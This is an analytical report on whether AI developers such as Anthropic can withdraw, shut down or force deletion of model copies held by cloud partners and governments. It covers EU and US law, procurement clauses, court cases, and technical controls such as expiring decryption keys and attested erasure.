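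The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, says on the AI Act Service Desk that it prefers to start with technical discussions. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to competition law, in which companies under investigation often offer to change their behaviour.

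Article 93 applies to the provider, broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, which for Claude is Anthropic. If the Commission asked Anthropic to recall a version of Claude, Anthropic could shut down the copies it runs itself, but it would have to ask AWS to remove the model from Bedrock. Article 93 does not give Anthropic any new right to make AWS do this, so Anthropic would need that right in its contract. If AWS refused, the Commission would have to decide whether to fine Anthropic for not removing a model it could not remove alone.

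AWS would probably cooperate, since it sells many other services in Europe and would not want a dispute with the Commission. The Act also gives national authorities powers over AI systems, the products built with models, including the power to issue some orders to companies that distribute or use a system. A recalled model would therefore be difficult to sell openly in Europe, even for a company that Article 93 does not mention.

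None of this necessarily requires AWS to erase anything. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure aimed at returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the same meaning applies to models, AWS could comply by blocking European customers while keeping the weights on its servers in Ireland and Stockholm. Customers elsewhere could still use the copies in Virginia or Tokyo. The Commission could ask for more, but deleting every copy in the world would go far beyond taking a model off the EU market.

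The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. A provider that had followed every rule and then discovered a dangerous flaw could presumably withdraw the model voluntarily, but it could not rely on such an order to persuade a reluctant partner.

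The same regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model when it evaluates the model. That could help officials find the copies. But the provider must again arrange the access, and Anthropic cannot let officials into Bedrock accounts that it cannot enter itself.

### Do any shutdown laws cover partners' copies?

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required a developer, before it began training a large model, to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown." California's legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

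The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model and the operation of any version "controlled by a developer". This covered unmodified copies and many fine-tuned ones, but only if the developer controlled them, and the bill did not define control. On the most natural reading, the duty would not have covered a copy in an account that only AWS could enter, or one on the Pentagon's classified networks. A full shutdown also required only that the models stop running, so a developer could have kept the files.

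CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish and follow their safety plans. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics of the earlier shutdown requirement had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open models.

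California's AI Transparency Act places a duty directly on a company other than the developer, which SB 1047's shutdown provision did not do. The Act requires large providers of AI image, video and audio generators to build in hidden labels that identify what the systems produce. As Henderson and Lemley describe it, a provider that learns that a licensee has disabled this labelling must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. However, this duty applies only to a failure to label content, and the licensee does not have to delete the system. The legislature postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026.

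The federal government can also restrict a model quickly without a shutdown law. According to CSIS, it used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls apply to whoever supplies the restricted technology, so they can bind a cloud company as well as a developer. They could stop a cloud company from serving foreign users or sending the weights abroad, but they would not make it erase a copy in the United States.

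Interest in shutdown powers has since returned. In September, Newsom ordered an expert panel to develop new safety measures, according to Chen's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (2026). Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted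 it approved before the new Congress took office.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that such proposals leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. For copies outside the developer's control, the switch's scope matters most. A law covering only the systems a developer runs would leave the same gap as SB 1047. If the law covered every deployed copy, Anthropic could no longer give Claude to AWS on the present terms. It would need either a dependable promise from AWS to stop the model on request or a technical way to stop it without AWS's help.

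## Could a developer make a government delete its copy?

A government can keep a disputed copy more easily than a company can. Under a principle called sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented by statute to many kinds of lawsuit, but those statutes limit what a court may order. In contract and copyright disputes, the developer can usually win only money, so the government would probably keep the weights even if it lost.

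### What a contract claim can achieve

The US government's main consent to be sued over contracts is in the Tucker Act of 1887, which sends most large claims to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. That court awards damages. With a few exceptions, such as disputes over which bidder should have won a contract, it cannot order an agency to keep a promise. Other federal courts can order agencies to obey the law, but they have mostly refused to let companies use that power to enforce contracts.

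For most purchases, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 requires the developer to submit a written claim to the contracting officer, the agency employee in charge of the contract, before suing. The officer has 60 days to decide the claim, or to set a later date if it exceeds $100,000. The developer can then appeal to a board within 90 days or sue within a year. Only the company that signed the contract with the government can use this process, so a developer that supplied its model through Palantir would need Palantir to bring the claim. The Pentagon's "other transaction agreements" generally fall outside the Act.

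The developer could also ask the Court of Federal Claims to rule on whether the government still has a right to the model, because the court can hear some disputes that aren't about money, including those over rights in intangible property. A ruling that the right had ended would not require anyone to delete a copy, but it would make further use of the model hard for agency lawyers to defend and would strengthen a later claim for payment.

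Trade secret law is useful against companies but gives a developer little help against the government. The federal trade secret statute exempts lawful activity by government bodies. A separate criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and in *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982) the D.C. Circuit let a company seek an order to stop the Coast Guard from releasing technical data that the company claimed as its own. A developer might therefore be able to stop the Pentagon from giving its weights to a competitor, but the ban on disclosure does not cover keeping the weights on a classified server.

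In 2026, Anthropic won orders against the government from a court in California. But its claims were based on the Constitution and the limits of agencies' legal powers, and it asked the court to undo a punishment, not to order the return of its model.

### The government can infringe a copyright and pay later

A court can order a company to destroy copies that infringe a copyright. When the federal government is the infringer, the owner's only remedy under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b) is to sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, Judge Stark (2025) repeated an earlier court's description of what the government takes in such a case as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license", which in effect lets the government take a licence first and argue about the price afterward.

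The same rule protects contractors that copy something for the government with its authorisation or consent, and the consent can be implied. In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2019), the government argued that it was not responsible for copies a contractor had made in its own laboratories. Judge Bruggink rejected this because an official had approved work that could not be done without copying the software. So if AWS or Palantir ran a model for the Pentagon after the licence had ended, the developer would probably have to bring its copyright claim against the United States, for money, instead of asking a court to stop the contractor.

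The developer would still have a contract claim against the contractor, and an ordinary court could in theory order deletion, but the judge would have to weigh the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training, largely because it gave great weight to the Navy's need to prepare for war. A company asking a judge to remove a model from active military use could expect to lose for a similar reason.

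*Bitmanagement* and *4DD* are the closest precedents for an agency that has more copies than it paid for. Both cases concern ordinary software that the supplier had sold through a reseller.

| | *Bitmanagement* | *4DD* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the software | Showing Navy bases in three dimensions | Combining military and veterans' health records |
| Licence | Up to 20 simultaneous users, from 2012 | 64 processor cores, 50 user seats and one backup copy |
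| What the court found | 429,567 copies | 290,334 cores and 171,421 seats beyond the licence |
| Compensation sought | $85.9 million | More than $5 billion |
| Award | $154,400 | About $12.7 million, now partly vacated |
| From lawsuit to latest ruling | July 2016 to January 2025 | August 2015 to July 2026, and still unfinished |

Bitmanagement let the Navy install its program widely on condition that a tracking tool, Flexera, limited how many people used it at once. Flexera didn't work as intended, and in 2021 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, held that the Navy had broken a condition of its licence and that its copying was therefore infringement. Bitmanagement wanted $200 for each copy. As Stark explains, the court instead asked what price the two sides would have agreed on just before the infringement began, and concluded that it would have depended mainly on use.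 It awarded about 36 cents a copy.

On this reasoning, a developer would get very little compensation for a copy of its weights that an agency stored and never ran. Suppose an agency has a licence to run a model on 10 servers, but runs it on 15 and keeps 200 idle backups. A court would probably care much more about the five extra servers than about the backups, although a thief could use any of the 200. The trial judge in *4DD* priced backups at 20 per cent of what the government owed for the other copies, and copies in a computer's working memory at nothing.

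Those figures may change, because the appeals court sent *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* back in July 2026 (Hughes, 2026). It found that the trial judge should not have lowered the price to reflect the project's later cancellation, which neither side could have foreseen when the infringement began. It also struck out an amount based on damages for wilful infringement, because the government owes only compensation, not a penalty. An agency that knowingly kept a model would therefore owe no more than one that forgot to delete it.

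An AI developer would start from a weaker position than either software company, because copyright may not protect model weights, which, unlike the companies' programs, were not written by people. If it doesn't, the developer can't use section 1498(b), but it could still claim that the government had taken its property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but the remedy for a taking is again payment.

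### How deletion destroyed the evidence

4DD's software could have reported each new installation to the company, but the agency had this feature disabled because, according to Hughes, it posed a security risk on government networks. 4DD had to rely on the agency's own count. In August 2014, 4DD asked for payment for an estimated 68 extra cores. The two sides settled on 168, and the government paid about $1.7 million. The trial judge later put the number of extra cores at more than 1,700 times the 168 they had agreed on.

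During the talks, an official ordered the deletion of every copy in the agency's test centre, and nobody told 4DD. The agency reported that the centre was using 64 cores, the number it had licensed, but the official in charge of the licence later testified to having "no idea" how many were in use, according to Bruggink. 4DD sued on 28 August 2015. On 26 September, the agency had the centre's hard drives shredded, 17 days after the Justice Department had told the Pentagon to preserve evidence. Staff were still wiping laptops in August 2017. The court imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions on the government and drew conclusions against it where evidence was missing.

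Deleting the weights could also destroy evidence. If the developer suspects that an agency ran too many copies or altered the model without permission, the files and logs may be its only proof. The agency has to keep relevant evidence once a reasonable party would expect a lawsuit, so threatening to sue over deletion could delay the deletion by years. The developer would do better to ask first for a list of where the copies are, the files' fingerprints and the usage logs, and to agree that one sealed copy may stay as evidence.

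The government also argued that many of 4DD's deleted copies were "nonfunctional", because nobody had configured them to run, and that it was free to erase them. Bruggink was not persuaded, because nobody had used that word during the project and the deletion orders gave "a license issue" as the reason. An agency might try the same argument about weights it had stored without the software to run them, but the argument is weaker there because a skilled engineer could supply that software.

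### Do the purchasing rules let a supplier withdraw a model?

Under the General Services Administration's (GSA) standard terms for commercial products, a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows (clause *552.212-4*, paragraph (w)). A supplier that believes the government has broken the agreement must bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime. A separate clause on suppliers' licence terms, *552.232-78*, has the same rule. In a notice on GovInfo, the government's publications website, GSA explained its concern that commercial licences may let a supplier end the agreement over an alleged breach, although federal contractors must "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is over.

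This rule has the most effect where the developer could otherwise cut the government off by itself. Many civilian agencies use models through an online service that the developer could stop within minutes, but under the rule it would have to keep the service running while it argued its case. On a classified network, the developer can't reach the copy anyway, so the rule mainly stops it from declaring the licence over.

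The words "except as allowed by this contract" still allow a right of withdrawal that both sides agreed to in advance, and the rule doesn't extend a licence that expires on its own. A developer worried about old copies would therefore be safer granting a series of short licences than one long licence it hoped to revoke. If the government kept the file anyway, the developer could still claim only money.

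The Pentagon's rules on commercial software give the developer a better starting point. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026) directs contracting officers to subpart 227.72 of the defence regulations. Under that subpart's long-standing rule, the Pentagon accepts the licence a supplier normally offers the public, unless it conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet the department's needs. The Pentagon gets only the rights in that licence. If a developer's normal licence required deletion on expiry, the Pentagon would have to accept that duty or negotiate it away. It is uncertain whether weights count as software, because the defence rules treat computer databases separately and a file of billions of numbers looks more like a database than a program.

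### The AI clause that GSA wrote in 2026

In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause specifically for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's policies, though the supplier would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights. On its face, the clause would have prevented a supplier from revoking the licence even after finding a dangerous flaw.

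Under another part of the same draft, a supplier had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a model's successor for at least 30 days before discontinuing the model, or 15 days for a minor version. So a supplier could apparently replace an unsafe model but not simply remove it.

The draft also imposed a strict duty to delete, but only on the supplier. When the contract ended, the supplier had to erase the government's data and any model customised for the government, including backups and derivatives, and certify in writing that it had done so. A developer would want a similar return-or-destroy clause for its own weights. The government would also have owned the customised models, while the supplier kept the base model. A fine-tuned copy contains both, so a developer that wanted it erased would have been asking the government to destroy its own property.

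GSA retreated from the broad licence in a June revision, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It released the final text in late September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets the agency use new contract language before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

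The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas earlier drafts tied suspension to performance problems. Neither Will's article nor Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a matching right for the supplier. According to Wiley Rein, the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a developer couldn't use its usual online terms to get around it. The duty to offer a successor model seems to have survived, since *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the final clause as pairing notice of a model change with access to the replacement. If the government terminates a contract because the supplier failed to perform, the supplier may have to pay the cost of taking the model out of use, up to 25 per cent of the order's value. The clause makes withdrawal slower and more expensive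 but doesn't appear to forbid it.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The provision covers what the Pentagon may do with a model, not how long it may keep the model. A developer could accept it and still set an end date or reserve a right to replace a defective model. The developer would have much more trouble reserving a right to withdraw a model because it objected to a lawful use, since the Pentagon would see that as a usage restriction.

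### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The government could make a developer supply more copies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

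The government would have its best case if it ordered a model the developer already sold, on the developer's usual terms. An order that changed those terms would be harder to justify. The regulations that implement the Act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not sell. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were regular terms, and that a version of Claude retrained to refuse less was a product it did not supply. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means matters like price and payment, not conditions on how the armed forces operate. No court has decided this question for AI models.

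The government does not need the Act to keep a copy it already has, but it could use the Act to stop the developer from having that copy deleted. Suppose AWS had promised a developer that it would erase a model within 30 days of a request, and the Pentagon wanted to keep the model. The Pentagon could place a priority order requiring AWS to continue hosting it. AWS would then have a legal duty that conflicted with its promise, and the Act shields companies from damages for complying with such an order. The developer might not be able to recover damages from AWS either, and would have to seek compensation from the government instead.

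### Copies the developer is not allowed to see

A developer with a security clearance may still be unable to inspect copies of its model on a classified network. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But a facility clearance only makes a company eligible for classified work. Officials still decide whether its employees need to see a particular system, and they are unlikely to let a company that is suing them search it.

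Secrecy can also end a lawsuit. Under the state secrets privilege, the US government may withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft. The manufacturers blamed the delays on the government's failure to share secret technology, and the courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began, so neither could recover the money it claimed from the other. If a court did the same in a dispute over weights, the government would keep its copy.

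A developer could lower this risk by keeping its claim narrow. For example, a judge could decide whether a licence had expired by reading the contract, without learning what the military used the model for. But a claim that the Pentagon had misused the model or hidden extra copies would depend on secret facts.

### Should a military supplier have a right of withdrawal?

The armed forces have good reason to resist giving a developer the right to withdraw a model. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will stay available. The developer might withdraw it because it misjudged a danger or came under pressure from investors or a foreign government. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, also answer to the public for military decisions. At the February meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth said that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have "any veto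 power" over it. That objection is stronger against a right to withdraw a working model without warning than it was against Anthropic's limits, which were purely contractual.

Agreed exit terms would deal with most of this objection. A contract could require a year's notice, which is more realistic than the 30 days in GSA's draft, since the Pentagon had not finished replacing Claude after six months. It could also rule out withdrawal during an operation and require the developer to supply a replacement for the Pentagon to test first. Earlier withdrawal could be limited to serious defects confirmed by independent experts with security clearances. The Pentagon could restrict the riskiest uses of a defective model at once and erase the weights later. At the end, an official with access to the network would sign a certificate of destruction listing every place the weights were stored.

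These terms would protect the Pentagon better than the developer. If the developer tried to leave early, it would be in breach and could face a priority order under the Defense Production Act. If the Pentagon kept the model past the deadline, the developer would again have only a claim for money. That claim would be more useful if the contract set a monthly fee for delay. At $1 million a month, for example, keeping a copy 18 months too long would cost the government $18 million, and the developer would not have to prove its loss. The Pentagon might still decide to pay the fee and keep the model. The fee would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts do not enforce penalties. It would also need a cap, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

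### Suing the Crown in Britain

British law reaches a similar result more directly. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue central government, known in law as the Crown, for breach of contract and many other wrongs. But section 21 bars courts from granting an injunction or ordering specific performance against the Crown in such cases, or making it hand over property. The court can instead declare each side's rights. If the Ministry of Defence kept a model after its licence had expired, the developer could win damages and a declaration that the ministry had no right to the weights, but not an order to erase them.

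A declaration may be enough, because British governments normally act on them. Courts can also issue injunctions against ministers when reviewing whether officials have used their public powers lawfully. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed this in *M v Home Office* (1993) and upheld a finding of contempt against a home secretary. An ordinary dispute about a software licence would not usually qualify for this kind of review. Section 21 does not protect local councils and other public bodies outside the Crown, so a court could order one of them to delete a model much as it could order a company to.

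Britain also has a procedure for cases that depend on secrets. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge can hear national security evidence without the developer present, while a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the developer's interests. A British court might therefore be able to decide a dispute over a classified copy that an American court would have to abandon. The special advocate generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the developer, so the developer might never learn how many copies the ministry had.

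## Can technical controls cut off a copy without the holder's help?

A developer can try to ensure that a copy will stop working without its approval by encrypting the weights before delivery and keeping control of the key. The holder cannot run the model until the developer's system releases the key to an approved machine, and the machine loses the key unless the developer keeps renewing it. This does not help if the holder already has a readable copy of the weights.

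### How an expiring key works

The method relies on confidential computing, in which a chip keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a machine has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. The protected area lets the machine do this without exposing the weights to the holder.

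NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process in twelve steps. With some details from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the main ones are:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a policy that lists the software, chips and settings it will accept.
2. The holder stores the encrypted file and starts the approved program in the protected area of one of its machines.
3. The program asks a key server for the key, and the server sends back a random number that it has never used before.
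4. The machine's chips compute a fingerprint of the software they are running and sign a report containing it, the random number and a temporary public key. This report is the attestation.
5. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the policy, and looks for the random number, so the holder cannot reuse an old report.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key with the temporary public key, so that only the approved program can read it, and sends it over.
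7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering users.

A developer can add a time limit. A key is only a number and can't expire by itself, so the approved program has to enforce the limit. The program requests a renewal at regular intervals, and if none arrives in time, it wipes the key and the weights from memory and stops. If the holder removed this feature, the altered program would have a different fingerprint and the server would not send it the key. The program also needs a timer that the holder can't change, or the holder could keep the model running by setting the clock back.

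Both sides need to trust the program. If the holder wrote it, it might leak the weights, and if the developer wrote it, it might leak customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting both companies inspect the source code and build the program separately, then compare the results.

The key server could run in any of three places. The first is the developer's own account with the cloud company that hosts the model. This is convenient, but an intruder who took over the account could change the policy and decrypt the weights. The second is the developer's own machine elsewhere. The third is the protected area of the holder's machine, which RAND's two highest security levels in effect require because the key then never leaves that area. This third option protects best against theft, but the developer can't cut off the model by withholding a key that is already in the holder's building,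 unless the program also needs renewals from outside.

If each holder's copy is encrypted with its own key, the developer can cut off one holder without affecting the others by destroying that holder's key. This makes every copy encrypted with that key useless, including forgotten backups, which would solve much of the backup problem that makes return-or-destroy clauses so hard to write. It works only if nobody has saved the key or the decrypted weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups elsewhere can defeat the scheme.

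### What happens when the developer refuses

Suppose a cloud company runs a model on 1,000 connected servers. Every hour, each server asks a key server for a renewal, which lets it run for 24 hours from that moment. If the developer starts refusing renewals at noon on Monday, a server that renewed at 11:59 a.m. can run until 11:59 a.m. on Tuesday, so all the servers stop within a day without any action by the cloud company. The company couldn't prevent this by blocking the connection to the key server, because the renewals would still expire.

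Without a time limit, refusing the key has no immediate effect on a server that already has it in memory. NVIDIA's twelve steps end when the model starts accepting requests, so a developer that follows only those steps controls when a copy starts but not when it stops. The holder could keep the model running for months by avoiding restarts, but it could not add servers and would lose any that failed. If 2 per cent of the remaining servers failed or restarted each month, about 78 per cent (0.98¹²) of the original servers would still be running the model a year later.

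An air-gapped machine can't contact a key server outside the site. A server inside the site will keep releasing keys under its last policy until someone goes there to change the policy. The developer could instead deliver a signed permit on a physical disk every 90 days. If it withheld the next permit, the model would stop within 90 days. If the developer has already handed over a key with no time limit, refusing to issue another won't stop the model.

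Isolation also weakens the attestation. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* advises air-gapped sites to store in advance the reference data they need to check their accelerators. A site that relies on stored data may not learn that a manufacturer has since found a flaw in a component and withdrawn its approval.

### Who holds the keys in existing systems?

Amazon's Mantle, the newer of Bedrock's systems for running models, uses attestation, but apparently not to give developers control. AWS says that the Mantle services that handle model weights have signed attestations of their software, and that Mantle accepts only signed updates. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) adds that AWS staff have no way to log in to the underlying machines or read their memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed these claims in 2023, and AWS has since produced a 330,000-line machine-checked proof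 that the newest version of Nitro keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

These measures make theft harder, but AWS does not describe any key that a developer holds. AWS runs the models in accounts that developers cannot enter, so it presumably controls the keys too. According to Anthropic, Bedrock serves the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only through its other interface, not through Mantle.

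Withdrawing a model from Bedrock therefore still depends on AWS's cooperation, which AWS has given at least once. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog announced in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 would be "available again" on Bedrock, so AWS had stopped offering it for a time. It is unclear whether AWS erased the weights in between or only stopped loading them.

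Google sells something much closer to an expiring key. With the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, a customer buys a certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA accelerators, and a Google technician installs Gemini on it. According to Google Cloud, the server must regularly exchange a "heartbeat" with Google, which includes attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines running Gemini shut down until it resumes. Google does not say who holds the decryption keys, but it could presumably stop the model by refusing to answer the heartbeat. The encrypted files would probably remain on the customer's disks.

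The air-gapped version has no such connection. It runs on hardware that Google supplies, as Sambi (2026) explains in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. Google relies heavily on the contract to protect its models, which it would have less need to do if it could disable every copy itself. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, customers must limit who can copy the models and track the custody of every machine and disk that stores them. Government customers must delete or destroy the models when their order ends. Customers may also make a reasonable number of backup copies of Google's software.

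Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, offers Gemini on a single server that can run without a connection to Google. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off (VentureBeat, *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). If someone tampers with the protected area, the machine shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new model, the customer connects the server to Google over a private link or exchanges the server for another one.

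Driggers did not explain how an isolated server reloads Gemini after an ordinary power cut. Google can refuse the reload after each power cut only if the server has to get the model or a key from Google, rather than already having everything it needs on site.

NVIDIA says its own design is meant to give developers "exclusive control" of their weights on a customer's premises. The developer decides which machines may have the key, but the customer controls whether they run. In the version NVIDIA has tested, the key server uses software from the security company Fortanix, which can host it or install it for the customer. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with its protections, and that SpaceXAI would also bring its models to customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* puts performance with the protections at up to 98 per cent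 of an unprotected system's.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper presents a design and does not describe how Anthropic delivers Claude. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, describes the paper as the result of a research collaboration. One use the paper lists for such a system is deploying a model on a cloud company's machines "without sharing the model with the service provider". If Anthropic and AWS adopted that version for Bedrock, Anthropic could withhold the key to a copy, though it still could not log in and delete that copy.

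| System | Who holds the key | Could the developer stop a running copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Mantle | Apparently AWS | Only by asking AWS |
| Gemini on a connected Google server | Unclear, but Google takes part in the heartbeat | Probably, in about 30 minutes |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped system | Unclear | Not remotely |
| Gemini on Cirrascale's isolated server | Unclear | Not remotely |
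| NVIDIA's design | A key server that follows the developer's policy | Only if the developer adds a time limit |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The developer, or a server in the holder's protected area | Only if the developer adds a time limit |

### Can the holder break the protection?

All of this depends on the holder being unable to get into the protected area. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer a chip's secrets from clues such as timing. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, about a similar product, warns of attacks by people with deep physical access to the hardware. An ordinary hacker seldom has that access, but a holder does because it has custody of the machines.

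Researchers have found security flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected memory, which NVIDIA's design also depends on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's system, cites twelve papers on these flaws. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites two 2026 papers on attacks that use added hardware, one of which has "low-cost" in its title. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, but a holder that wants to break in has no reason to install them.

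The holder needs to extract the decrypted weights only once, because they are then an ordinary file that runs on any suitable machine without a key. If it extracted a chip's signing key instead, it could forge attestations and get the developer's server to release decryption keys to an unprotected machine.

A large cloud company is unlikely to attack its own servers to keep an old model, because it would lose far more by being caught than the model is worth. An intelligence agency may have the skills and much less to lose. Expiring keys are therefore most dependable against holders that would probably obey a court order anyway. They are still useful with such holders, because they work quickly and also cover forgotten backups, stolen disks and bankruptcies.

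### Is an expiring key a remote shut-off?

An expiring key is a form of remote shut-off, and customers may object to it for that reason. Anthropic had no remote shut-off for the Pentagon's copies of Claude, and an expiring key would have given it one. A government could also order the developer to refuse a foreign customer's renewals, or an intruder could disable the key server and stop every customer's copy at once.

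A copy can also stop by accident. Samsung SDS, an IT company, uses Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud for quality control in manufacturing, according to Sambi. A factory that used the connected version for this could lose the model because of a 31-minute internet outage. With a 90-day renewal period, the model would keep running through almost any outage, but the developer might have to wait three months for a dangerous model to stop.

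The contract could reduce these risks by limiting the reasons for a refusal and requiring notice except in an emergency. A neutral company could hold the key and withhold it only in agreed circumstances. That would also help if the developer went bankrupt, since a licensee's legal right to keep using a model is of little use once the key server is off. A US government contract would have to allow the arrangement explicitly, because the General Services Administration's terms otherwise forbid a supplier to suspend the government's rights.

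How much the objection matters depends on what the customer would use instead. A bank that would otherwise use an online service would depend on a developer that can close its account within minutes, so a copy on its own premises with a 90-day renewal period gives it more independence. An army that could otherwise get an ordinary copy, with no key to renew, would give up control by accepting one that needs renewal, and might reasonably refuse it for any system it needs in combat.

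### How would a developer know that a copy is gone?

Withholding the decryption key stops a model from running but leaves the encrypted file in place, and it doesn't work on the unencrypted copies that many holders have. A developer that wants proof of deletion can ask for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of destruction | A named person has taken responsibility for saying that the copies are gone | Copies the signer did not know about or chose to hide |
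| Audit | The machines and records the inspector saw were in order that day | Machines the inspector did not see, and false records |
| Inventory | Where the holder recorded its copies | Copies nobody recorded |
| Attested erasure | An approved program wiped a particular machine | Copies on any other machine |

In attested erasure, the developer sends a random number, an approved program wipes the key or the storage, and the chip signs a report that this program ran and finished. The developer has to trust the chip and the program, but not the holder's staff. Cirrascale promises to purge a server before replacing it, with the data "guaranteed" gone, but this is attested erasure only if the machine produces such a report.

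A stricter version needs less trust in the program. The developer fills the disks with random data and has the machine compute a fingerprint of all of it. The machine can produce the correct fingerprint only if it still has the data, which leaves no room on those disks for the weights. Google's certified server has six 15.36-terabyte drives for the virtual machines that run Gemini, or about 92 terabytes. Filling them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take a little over 20 hours, which is practical for one server but slow for thousands. The holder could also have copied the weights to another disk beforehand.

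Checking the known machines cannot show that no other copy exists. The best evidence is how the holder has handled the weights from the beginning. If the developer delivered only encrypted files, released keys only to attested machines and logged every release, then a hidden readable copy could exist only if someone had broken the protection or the approved program had leaked the weights. If the holder instead had an unencrypted file for two years, any engineer with access could have copied it, and even a perfect audit at the end could not rule that out.

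### A copy that a customer's employee leaked

The leak of a Mistral model shows how little the original holder can achieve by deleting its copy. Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted a large language model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A link appeared the same day on 4chan, an anonymous message board. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed a few days later that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

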